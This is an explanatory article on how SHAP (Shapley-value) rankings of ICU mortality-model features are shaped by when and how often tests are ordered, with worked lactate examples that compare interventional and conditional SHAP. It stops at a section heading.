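# Shapley-value explanations of clinical prediction models when top features record how and when tests were ordered

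## What is a Shapley value, and what goes into a hospital prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes facts from a patient's record and returns a probability, such as the chance that someone who has just entered an intensive care unit (ICU) will die within 30 days. Researchers fit these models to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Some models combine more than a thousand inputs in ways that nobody can follow by eye, so their builders often publish a ranking of the inputs that moved the predictions most. SHAP is a common tool for producing that ranking. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide each prediction among the inputs.

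ICU records make such a ranking harder to interpret than it seems. Nurses and monitors record some measurements for every patient around the clock, but others, especially blood tests, enter the record only when a clinician orders them. The model's inputs therefore reflect both the test results and the decisions to order the tests.

### From the bedside to a table

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman arrives in the ICU at noon with a suspected severe infection. A monitor tracks her heart rate continuously, and a nurse enters a reading in the chart every hour. At one o'clock a doctor orders a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and the result is 4.0 mmol/L. A second lactate test at five o'clock shows 3.1 mmol/L. Nobody orders bilirubin, a test of liver function. By six o'clock the hospital's computer holds six heart rates, two lactate results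 and no bilirubin result.

Hospital systems store such readings as long lists, with one line per reading. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database from a Boston hospital in which one table holds what staff chart at the bedside and another holds laboratory results. Each bedside entry has a chart time, when the reading applied, and a store time, when staff validated it. The gap matters because a model that predicts at six hours must not use a result that staff filed at seven. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on data from the first six hours in the ICU to predict death within 30 days, and excluded every record that staff filed after those six hours. This removed 11.0% of the bedside records and 10.4% of the laboratory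 records.

A model also needs the same columns for every patient, however many readings each one has. Ismukhamedova and colleagues solved this by reducing each item to five numbers. For the invented patient, their recipe gives:

| Item | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Last | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 103 | 88 | 112 | 112 | 6 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.55 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2 |
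| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 |

She had no bilirubin test, so the first four bilirubin numbers are averages (invented, like the rest) from the patients on whom the researchers fitted the model. Filling a gap this way is called imputation, and it is meant to keep the model from treating a missing result as an extreme one. The count stays at its true value of zero, so the model can still use the absence of the test as a signal. In the actual study, 122 bedside items and 195 laboratory items had five columns each, for 1,585 columns, and age and sex brought the total to 1,587.

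Other teams handle gaps differently. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) divided each stay into five-minute steps and carried the last reading forward until a new one replaced it. Under that scheme, the woman's first lactate would fill 48 steps. They also gave some of their models a "density of measurement" for each variable, the share of steps that contain a real reading, which provides much the same information as a count. Other options are to add a missingness indicator, a yes/no column that marks a test as not done, or to leave the cell blank, since some models built from decision trees accept blanks.

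### Databases, severity scores and measures of accuracy

Only a few large ICU databases are open to outside researchers, and the same three recur throughout this literature. MIMIC-IV, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 in version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Many studies use its predecessor, MIMIC-III, from the same hospital. The eICU database covers 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). HiRID covers almost 34,000 admissions to the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, between 2008 and 2016, and stores most bedside readings every two minutes (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*).

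The three databases differ in how densely they record a patient's data. Six hours at Bern's resolution yield about 180 heart-rate readings, while a nurse who charts hourly records six. Documentation also varies among the hospitals in eICU, where 56 of the 208 have no entries in the table for continuous drug infusions. Counts also vary between patients. Pollard and colleagues found readings of pressure inside the skull for fewer than 1% of patients, but those patients averaged about 1,610 readings each, while patients with any heart-rate readings averaged 759. Johnson and colleagues plot the stay of one MIMIC-IV patient who had a cardiac arrest. The temperature readings cluster at the start because staff were deliberately controlling the patient's temperature then.

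Doctors were scoring the severity of illness long before anyone fitted machine-learning models to these databases. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* traces it to a working group that met in Versailles in 1994 and published the final version in 1996. SAPS-II, the second Simplified Acute Physiology Score, adds up points for a small set of mostly physiological measurements, and a published formula converts the total into a probability of death. Both scores use data from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Researchers usually compare new models with these scores, and a model that cannot beat them adds little.

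Researchers mostly compare models and scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested all three methods on 9,806 patients held out of the fitting. SOFA reached 0.731, SAPS-II 0.793 and the neural network 0.897, although the network used six hours of data and the scores used 24. AUROC also depends on how researchers build the columns. When Yèche and colleagues added four summaries per variable (minimum, maximum, mean and density) to a tree model on HiRID, its AUROC for death in the ICU rose from 0.888 to 0.905. They added all four together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from measurement density.

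AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. Log loss depends on how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened. For one patient, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient dies, the log loss is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% risk of death and 2.30 if it predicted 10%. A model's log loss is the average across patients, and lower is better.

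### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed his rule in 1953 for players who earn a total together and want to share it fairly. Let the players enter a room one at a time. Credit each with the rise in the total at the moment of entry. Do this for every possible order of entry and average the credits. Written out for player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players, where $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ earns by itself, the rule is

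$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ have entered before $i$. Three players can enter in six orders. A given player enters first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other players. The weights are therefore 1/3 for entering first, 1/3 for entering last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of entering second.

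To explain a prediction, let the input features be the players and the model's output the total. Then $v(S)$ is the average output of the model when only the features in $S$ take this patient's values. With no features fixed, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average prediction, the base value. For a model with two features the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

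which is half of what the feature adds alone plus half of what it adds last. Suppose the base value is a 10% risk of death. With the patient's age alone, the average prediction rises to 16%. With her breathing rate alone it rises to 14%, and with both it reaches 30%. Age gets half of 6 points plus half of 16, which is 11. Breathing rate gets half of 4 plus half of 14, which is 9. Together they account for the 20 points between the base value and the prediction. Separately the two features would have explained only 10 points. The other 10 arise from the combination, and the rule gives each feature half of them.

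Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought these ideas together under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Others had applied Shapley's formula to models before, in one case by refitting the model on every possible subset of inputs. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one number per feature, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that form:

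- Local accuracy: the base value and the SHAP values of all the features add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every group of other features, its SHAP value does not fall.

The name of the second condition can be confusing in a hospital, because the condition has nothing to do with tests that nobody ordered. Such a test still has columns in the table, and those columns can receive credit. For example, a linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of each is $w_i(x_i-\text{average of }x_i)$. The invented patient's four bilirubin result columns equal the averages, so their SHAP values are zero. Her bilirubin count is zero and the average count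 is above zero, so the count has a nonzero SHAP value unless its weight is zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the uniqueness result holds only for a fixed $v$. To fix $v$, researchers must choose how to fill in the absent features, either from the whole population (interventional SHAP) or from patients who resemble this one on the known features (conditional SHAP).

Exact calculation is also difficult because the number of groups doubles with every added feature, but it is feasible for tree models. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes/no questions, and a boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm that works through each tree once while tracking what proportion of all the groups would reach each end point. Its running time grows with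 $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of end points per tree and $D$ the depth. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used a model of long-term mortality with 79 features and 6,765 trees of depth four at most. That is roughly 1.7 million steps per person, compared with about 6 × 10²³ groups of features. The SHAP values of such models are often in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), in which case they add up on that scale and not in percentage points.

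Researchers usually estimate Shapley values for neural networks, so the values no longer add up exactly to the total they should. In the network of Ismukhamedova and colleagues, the sum was off by 28% to 35% on average. The ranking of features barely changed when they repeated the estimation, so they reported averages over 2,000 patients and five copies of the network and warned that the explanations for single patients are noisy.

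### From one patient to a ranking

A SHAP value applies to one feature and one patient. To rank features for a whole population, researchers average the values over many patients, ignoring their signs. If they kept the signs, a feature that raised the risk by 5 points for half the patients and lowered it by 5 for the rest would score zero. The standard bar chart shows each feature's average, called the mean absolute SHAP, with the largest at the top. In the network of Ismukhamedova and colleagues, age ranked first at 0.0192, followed by the last reading of motor response on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of consciousness, at 0.0072. The number of temperature readings was also in the top twelve.

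The bars have no direction, so the chart does not show whether more temperature readings went with a higher or lower predicted risk. The length of a bar also depends on how the table divides a measurement into columns. Heart rate had five columns in this model, and the best two ranked only 23rd and 31st. If the five columns carry much the same information and split the credit, those ranks understate the contribution of heart rate as a whole.

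A beeswarm plot shows the direction of each feature's contribution, which a bar plot leaves out. Each feature has a row, and each patient is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, with values that raise the predicted risk on the right. Its colour shows the feature's value, often red for high and blue for low. Dots pile up where many patients share a SHAP value. A row with red dots on the right and blue on the left means that high values raise the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues found long tails of dots to the right for many medical tests in their mortality model, and pointed out that a test with a short bar in the bar plot can still be extremely important for a few people.

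Neither plot shows why a feature matters. Zhang, Bolanos and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes*, ranked the inputs of a model that predicts death in hospital for MIMIC-III patients. They were surprised that the top feature was whether the notes mentioned pain. They suggested that good pain management may improve outcomes, or that a mention of pain may just mean the patient was conscious enough to complain of it.

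## Why does ordering a test predict how ill a patient is?

Many entries in a hospital record, like a mention of pain, are made for a reason that can predict the outcome even when the content of the entry does not.

*Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 articles on how to use informative presence and informative observation in clinical prediction. It defines informative presence as the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carrying information about the patient's health. Informative observation means that the timing, frequency or intensity of a patient's readings carries information about how the patient's health is changing. Informative observation extends informative presence to continuous time, so the term can cover both.

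Two people's blood pressure can illustrate informative presence. One person has a single reading, taken when the pressure was highest. The other's pressure stayed normal, and nobody measured it. The blood glucose of two ICU patients illustrates informative observation. One has many more readings than the other, probably because that patient's glucose was much higher and more variable.

Statisticians usually treat a gap in a table as a value that exists but wasn't recorded. Sisk and colleagues distinguish informative presence from this, because nobody intended to collect the data. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) draws a stricter distinction, calling the result of a test that was never done "structurally undefined". A patient's blood contains some amount of lactate whether or not anyone draws it, but a lactate result needs a specimen, an assay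 and a time stamp, and none of these exist without a test. The averages in the invented patient's bilirubin columns therefore stand in for a test that was never done.

An order can predict illness before anyone has seen the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a serious infection, and doctors order lactate for 80 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 patients with an order, 31% have a serious infection, compared with 3% of the 740 without one. Suppose a second hospital has the same patients and equally good doctors, but measures lactate in everyone on admission. Every patient there has an order, so having one predicts nothing.

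### How an order comes to carry information

Nurses and doctors notice things that never appear in the database, such as a patient's skin colour or a change in manner. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies from general wards and reported that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than through routine vital signs. A worried nurse then checks the patient more often, and those extra checks do appear in the database.

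CONCERN, an early-warning system from two large academic medical centres in the northeastern United States, uses nurses' extra checks. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how it counts the times nurses record vital signs, add comments, give as-needed drugs or withhold scheduled ones. The system treats entries at common and uncommon hours as separate features. It leaves out the values of the vital signs but uses 21 topics from the text of nursing notes, such as chest pain or general concern.

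One study compared CONCERN with two scores that grade vital signs alone, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The outcome was the first occurrence of death in hospital, cardiac arrest, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, a rapid response call or sepsis. With all three scores in one model, the hazard (the rate of such events at any moment) was 6.69 times as high for patients with a high CONCERN score as for those with a low one. The ratios were 1.74 for MEWS and 1.59 for NEWS. An event 48 hours after a high CONCERN score was about as likely as one six hours after a high MEWS or NEWS score.

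Part of that lead may come from the choice of outcome. Nurses who worry about a patient also call the rapid response team and press for a transfer, so a measure of their worry partly predicts their own later actions. This is less of a problem when the outcome is death or cardiac arrest.

Rossetti and colleagues also found a strong signal in the number of comments nurses attached to oxygen saturation readings. Nurses explained that they typically write such a comment when they repeatedly adjust a patient's supplemental oxygen to keep the reading normal. The reading then stays normal while the patient gets worse, and only the comment records the change.

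A rule sets the timing of other measurements. British hospitals use NEWS2, an updated version of NEWS, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) gives a minimum frequency of monitoring for each score: every 12 hours for a score of 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or more. The minimum therefore rises from two sets of readings a day at a score of 0 to 24 at a score of 5. The college's *Additional guidance* calls continuous monitoring essential from a score of 7.

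Under a rule like this, the count follows from values already in the record, so a model given every reading would gain little from it. A model given only the mean, minimum, maximum and last value lacks most of the day's history, so a high count adds the information that the patient's score stayed high for many hours.

Treatment protocols can have a similar effect, as with the temperature readings of the cardiac arrest patient in MIMIC-IV. If many patients with a large number of temperature readings are recovering from a cardiac arrest, the count will predict death whatever the temperatures were. This could be one reason the count ranked so high in the network of Ismukhamedova and colleagues.

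Staff also monitor patients more closely in some parts of a hospital than in others. A nurse on a general ward may chart vital signs only a few times a day instead of every hour. Doctors choose the ward partly by how ill the patient is, so the number of measurements reflects that choice. In a database that covers only intensive care, this effect can come only from differences between units.

Staffing and working hours also affect the record, and they have much less to do with the patient. Colacci, Loffler and colleagues (2026), in *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, examined 3.58 million blood draws from general medicine patients at 18 hospitals in Ontario. They excluded the emergency department, the ICU and the first 24 hours of each stay, where draws are usually urgent. Of the remaining draws, 30.3% were between 4 and 7 am, but the share ranged from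 6.9% at one hospital to 69.4% at another. The researchers think this variation reflects phlebotomy staffing and workflow, physicians' practices and quality improvement projects, but they had no data to test this. Patients with at least one early draw were only slightly sicker on admission than the others, with median severity scores of 20 and 17 respectively.

Understaffing can also leave fewer measurements in the record. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* cites a Europe-wide study in which 27% of nursing staff reported missing at least some necessary patient surveillance. Two equally ill patients can therefore have different measurement counts because one was on a ward short of nurses that day.

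A patient with few or no tests in the last few hours may be almost well or close to death. Shahin and colleagues distinguish a clinician's intention to order a test from the test itself, which does not happen if the patient first dies, goes home or moves to comfort care.

All of these influences end up in the same column. In the framework of Shahin and colleagues, the hospital affects the record through the kinds of patients it treats and through how its staff decide what to measure. The invented patient had a second lactate test at five o'clock. Her doctor may have thought she looked ill, the unit may have a rule that a high lactate needs a repeat, or the ICU may repeat the test for everyone at that hour. Her lactate count is 2 in each case, but it is related to how ill she is only in the first two.

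### When timing predicts better than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well ordering each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether hospital records would list a patient as alive three years later. They studied 669,452 patients, including inpatients, outpatients and emergency visitors, who had at least one visit to Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in the year to 27 July 2006. The records listed 95.0% of them as alive after three years. The researchers included every test with numeric results that at least 1,000 patients had in that year, except those related to HIV.

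The researchers first ignored the test results and, for each test, compared survival between patients who had it and patients who did not, adjusting for age, sex and race. An order was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even with a strict threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. For 211 of them, patients with an order were more likely to die. Patients with orders for blood gases, which doctors use to check breathing and acid balance, had some of the highest odds of death.

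For the other 22 tests, patients with an order were more likely to survive. These tests include cholesterol and other lipid tests, and prostate specific antigen, a screening test for prostate cancer. Doctors at the two hospitals typically order them at routine checkups, and people who come in for checkups are often in fairly good health. Whether an order predicts better or worse survival therefore depends on why doctors usually request that test.

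Agniel and colleagues examined the white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection, among other things. About a third of the patients (227,505) had the test, and 92.9% of them survived, a lower rate than among all patients. The tested patients were about four years older on average than the whole group, which explains some of the difference. After adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times those of patients without the test.

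The result mattered as well. Survival was 94.3% among patients with a normal count, 86.7% among those with a low count and 87.9% among those with a high one. But the circumstances of the test could cancel or reverse this pattern, as these three-year survival rates show:

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
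| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. Doctors also rarely repeat the test within a day, or order it at the weekend, unless they think the patient is ill. Inpatients accounted for a far larger share of early-morning tests than of afternoon tests. Separating them from other patients explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

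They then compared how well timing and results predicted survival. For each test, one model used the result and any flag that marked it as high or low, and another used the hour and day of the week. Where a patient had two consecutive tests of the same kind, the models used both, and the timing model also included the number of hours between them. All the models included age, sex and race. For 36 of the 210 tests with enough pairs, neither timing nor results improved the prediction. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than results did. These included white cells, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), bilirubin and potassium. Results were the better predictor for lactate, haemoglobin and troponin (a marker of heart damage). For 127 tests, a model that used both timing and results predicted survival better than a model that used only one of them.

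The interval between tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the test value (56) and the hour of the day (47). When the models used only one test per patient, and so had no interval, the test value and the hour were nearly tied. The value was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. For readmission within 30 days, the timing of pairs of tests predicted better than their results for 56 of 70 tests.

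Comparing a test's timing with its result is somewhat uneven, because a white cell count is one number, while the decision to repeat it within a day draws on everything the doctor knows, including the examination, the patient's history and other test results. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models that covered one kind of test at a time, and they caution that they aimed to compare the two kinds of information, not to predict survival accurately. They found that timing often predicts survival better than a single result, but it is unclear how timing would compare with 30 results together. Some tests also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may itself carry a little biological information.

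The 4 am figure probably does not apply well to intensive care. In a population that includes outpatients, a blood test at 4 am mostly marks someone who is in hospital. Every ICU patient is in hospital, and staff on some units may draw blood from nearly everyone before dawn. The time between tests, or the number of tests, seems more likely to matter there than the hour.

### Sicker patients have longer records

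Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested whether sicker patients have more data in their records. Most severity indices are calculated from the record and are affected by its gaps, so the researchers measured health by American Society of Anesthesiologists class, which an anaesthetist assigns after assessing the patient in person and consulting whatever other information is available. Class 1 is a healthy patient, and class 4 is a patient with severe disease that constantly threatens life.

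The sample was 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals in New York. For each one, the researchers counted the days in the previous year with at least one laboratory result, and the days with at least one medication order. They then compared the classes, adjusting for age, sex, emergency status, type of admission, diagnosis and procedure:

| Class | Days with laboratory results, relative to class 1 | Days with medication orders, relative to class 1 |
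|---|---|---|
| 2 (mild disease) | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3 (severe disease) | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4 (constant threat to life) | 5.05 | 6.85 |

Before adjustment, patients in the two healthiest classes had almost the same average number of days with laboratory results, 2.9 in class 1 and 3.0 in class 2. One likely reason is that 18% of the sample were women with uncomplicated pregnancies or living organ donors. Nearly all of them were in class 1 or 2, but they averaged 6.5 days with results, against 3.4 for everyone else, because antenatal care and donor assessment involve routine tests. A model that predicted higher risk for patients with more days of results would overestimate their risk unless it also had a column for pregnancy or donation.

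The number of days with laboratory results also varied by setting, averaging 7.2 for patients who were already in hospital before their anaesthesia and 2.1 for outpatients. The ratios are large and rise steadily with each class, but their exact size may differ elsewhere because the study covers only people who had anaesthesia in one hospital network.

Rusanov and colleagues were mainly worried about how researchers choose patients. Many studies keep only people with enough data to analyse. In one study they cite, 59.7% of 122,270 eligible patients met that requirement. If sicker people have fuller records, a model built on the remaining patients learns from a sicker group than the one it will be used on.

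### Differences by age, sex and ethnicity

If illness alone determined how often patients were measured, two equally ill patients in the same ICU should have about the same number of readings. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, using 23,426 adults in MIMIC-III. They counted vital signs and laboratory tests in the first 24 hours and compared groups after adjusting for SOFA, SAPS-II and other characteristics, including insurance and language.

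Age had one of the largest effects. Patients aged 65 and over had 12.2 temperature readings on average, against 9.7 for patients aged 18 to 30. Laboratory tests, however, became less frequent with age, even after the adjustment. A high count of vital signs and a low count of blood tests can therefore both partly reflect the patient's age. The differences between the sexes were smaller. Men had 12.2 temperature readings against 11.3 for women, and the frequency of other vital signs did not differ significantly.

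White patients had more readings of most vital signs than Black patients. The heart rate figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024).

| Readings in the first 24 hours | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 | 4% fewer |
| Heart rate | 31.1 | 30.1 | 3% fewer |
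| Oxygen saturation | 30.6 | 28.8 | 6% fewer |
| Temperature | 11.7 | 9.7 | 18% fewer |
| Haematocrit (a blood test) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 9% fewer |

Hispanic patients had 32.4 blood pressure readings, slightly fewer than Black patients. Laboratory tests other than haematocrit showed no consistent pattern by ethnicity. Except for temperature, most of these gaps are one or two readings in a day, and the large sample makes even small gaps statistically significant.

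The study cannot show why the gaps exist. Staff may watch some equally ill patients less closely, but the groups may also differ in ways that the severity scores don't measure. SOFA and SAPS-II come from the same records as the counts, a problem Rusanov and colleagues avoided by using the anaesthetist's assessment. Shi and colleagues also included only patients with an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery for continuous blood pressure monitoring, so the comparison doesn't measure any difference in who receives one. Their counts reflect what nurses verified in the chart, and they note that low staffing or a crisis can delay verification. All the patients came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

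Even small differences in counts can affect a prediction, because a model's inputs don't show why a count is low. In the same data, a model that used only counts and gaps predicted death within the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76. If such a model associates fewer temperature readings with lower risk, it will give a Black patient with fewer readings a slightly lower risk than an equally ill White patient, even if race is not an input.

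Racial and ethnic gaps in testing can be much wider for a test that needs a deliberate decision. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* found that, at several hospitals, White patients had at least one arterial blood gas test in 5.6% of hospital encounters, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%, although their scores for breathing and circulation were similar. The groups had repeat tests about equally often, so the difference arose mainly in the decision to do the first test, which is what a missingness indicator records.

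Test ordering also varies with income, at least outside hospital. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) estimated that patients who came to a clinic were more likely to have blood tests for glucose, white cells and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) if they lived in neighbourhoods with higher median incomes. Glucose tests were also more common among people already diagnosed with diabetes, whose doctors were monitoring the disease.

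## How is credit divided between a test's result and the fact that it was ordered?

When a model uses both the result of a test and the decision to order it, the Shapley rule divides the credit between them. The split depends on which version of SHAP researchers choose and on the value they store when there is no result, even if every patient's prediction stays the same.

### A lactate test in 1,000 patients

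Suppose an ICU has 1,000 patients, and doctors order a lactate test for 400 of them:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Normal result | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| High result | 100 | 40 | 40% |

In all, 115 patients die, so the base value is 0.115. Patients with a normal lactate result die three times as often as untested patients, because doctors order the test for people who look ill.

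The model has two yes/no columns. "Ordered" is 1 for every patient who had the test. "High" is 1 for patients with a high result and 0 for everyone else, including those with no test. This formula gives the exact risk in all three groups:

$$\text{risk}=0.05+0.10\times\text{ordered}+0.25\times\text{high}$$

For a linear model, an interventional SHAP value is again the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that this holds even when the features are correlated. "Ordered" averages 0.4 and "high" averages 0.1. For a patient with a normal result, the two SHAP values are therefore:

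- Ordered: 0.10 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.06
- High: 0.25 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.025

The test order raises the patient's predicted risk by 6 percentage points, and the normal result lowers it by 2.5. These two Shapley values add up to 0.035, which brings the prediction from the base value of 0.115 to 0.15.

A patient with no test gets −0.04 for "ordered" and −0.025 for "high". The −0.025 is credit for a result that does not exist. The patient gets it because the table stores a 0 in their "high" column, and 0 is below that column's average.

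Over all 1,000 patients, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.048 for "ordered" and 0.045 for "high", so the order ranks above the result although its coefficient is less than half as large. In a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value of a yes/no column is the size of its coefficient times 2*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of patients with a 1. This factor is 0.48 for the order, which 40% of patients had, and 0.18 for the high result, which 10% had. The order ranks higher because it splits the patients into two large groups, even though a high lactate changes the prediction more for the few patients who have one.

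Under the same formula, the ranking depends on how often local doctors order the test. If they ordered lactate for everyone, *p* would be 1 and the "ordered" column would score zero, whatever its coefficient.

### What conditional SHAP does differently

When the calculation for a patient who had the test has fixed "ordered" at 1 but not yet fixed "high", interventional SHAP draws the value of "high" from all 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have a high result, and gets an average risk of 0.175. Conditional SHAP draws it only from the 400 patients who had the test, of whom 25% have a high result, and gets 0.2125.

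For a patient with a normal result, conditional SHAP needs four averages:

- With nothing fixed, the average risk is 0.115.
- With only "ordered" fixed at 1, it is 0.2125.
- With only "high" fixed at 0, it is 0.0833, the average over the 900 patients without a high result.
- With both fixed, it is 0.15.

The two-feature formula then gives the order ½(0.2125 − 0.115) + ½(0.15 − 0.0833) = +0.082 and the result ½(0.0833 − 0.115) + ½(0.15 − 0.2125) = −0.047. Both values are larger in magnitude than under interventional SHAP, but their sum is the same, 0.035. Because a test order makes a high result more likely, conditional SHAP credits the order with some of the danger of high results. The normal result therefore gets a more negative value to offset this credit.

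| | Ordered, interventional | High, interventional | Ordered, conditional | High, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | −0.040 | −0.025 | −0.049 | −0.016 |
| Normal result | +0.060 | −0.025 | +0.082 | −0.047 |
| High result | +0.060 | +0.225 | +0.049 | +0.236 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.047 |

The order ranks first under both versions, but its lead over the result is 7% under interventional SHAP and 25% under conditional SHAP.

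### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but because these are hard to calculate, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which amounts to the interventional version of SHAP. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this approximation was the right definition and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

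In their argument, the model is a machine whose inputs cause its output. To measure the effect of one input, they set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. Any correlation between that input and other facts about the patient exists outside the model and doesn't affect how it works.

Conditional and interventional SHAP can divide credit differently between correlated columns. For example, a model might have two yes/no columns, return the first and ignore the second. In the data, the columns are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the rows. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the columns. Conditional SHAP gives each column 0.25, although the model never uses the second. Interventional SHAP gives the first column the full 0.5.

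The lactate example has a similar problem. Suppose a simpler model uses only "ordered" and predicts 5% for patients with no test and 21.25% for all others. A patient with a high lactate gets a prediction 9.75 percentage points above the base value, and conditional SHAP assigns half of that, about 4.9 points, to the result. A doctor reading this explanation might think the high lactate had raised the predicted risk, but a normal result would have given the same prediction.

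Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) took the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They wrote that features in real data are very rarely independent, and that assuming they are "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They developed several ways to estimate the conditional averages and tested them on simulated data. With three features, all of their methods did better than the standard one once the correlation was above 0.05. With ten skewed features, the average error was 0.199 for their best method and 1.182 for the standard one. It was 1.181 for Tree SHAP, the algorithm for tree models, which is supposed to allow for some of the dependence.

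These errors measure the distance from the exact conditional values, so the simulations show that the new methods estimate conditional SHAP well. The simulations cannot show that conditional SHAP is the better definition, a claim Janzing and colleagues dispute.

The choice of method can greatly change the explanation for one person. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the standard one.

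#### Impossible patients

Interventional SHAP has its own weakness in combining values that cannot occur together. For a patient with a high lactate, the calculation fixes "high" at 1 and draws the value of "ordered" from the whole population. In 60% of the draws, the model predicts the risk of someone with a high result and no test.

The lactate formula gives this impossible patient a risk of 30%. Nothing in the data supports or contradicts that number, and another model could give a different one. For example, a small decision tree could predict 40% whenever the result is high, and otherwise 15% if the test was ordered and 5% if it wasn't. The tree matches the formula for all 1,000 real patients but gives the impossible patient a risk of 40%.

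That difference reverses the ranking. For the tree, interventional SHAP gives 0.042 to the order and 0.051 to the result. Conditional SHAP doesn't use impossible patients, so its values stay at 0.059 for the order and 0.047 for the result. Two models with identical predictions for every possible ICU patient can therefore have different top features under interventional SHAP.

#### True to the model or true to the data

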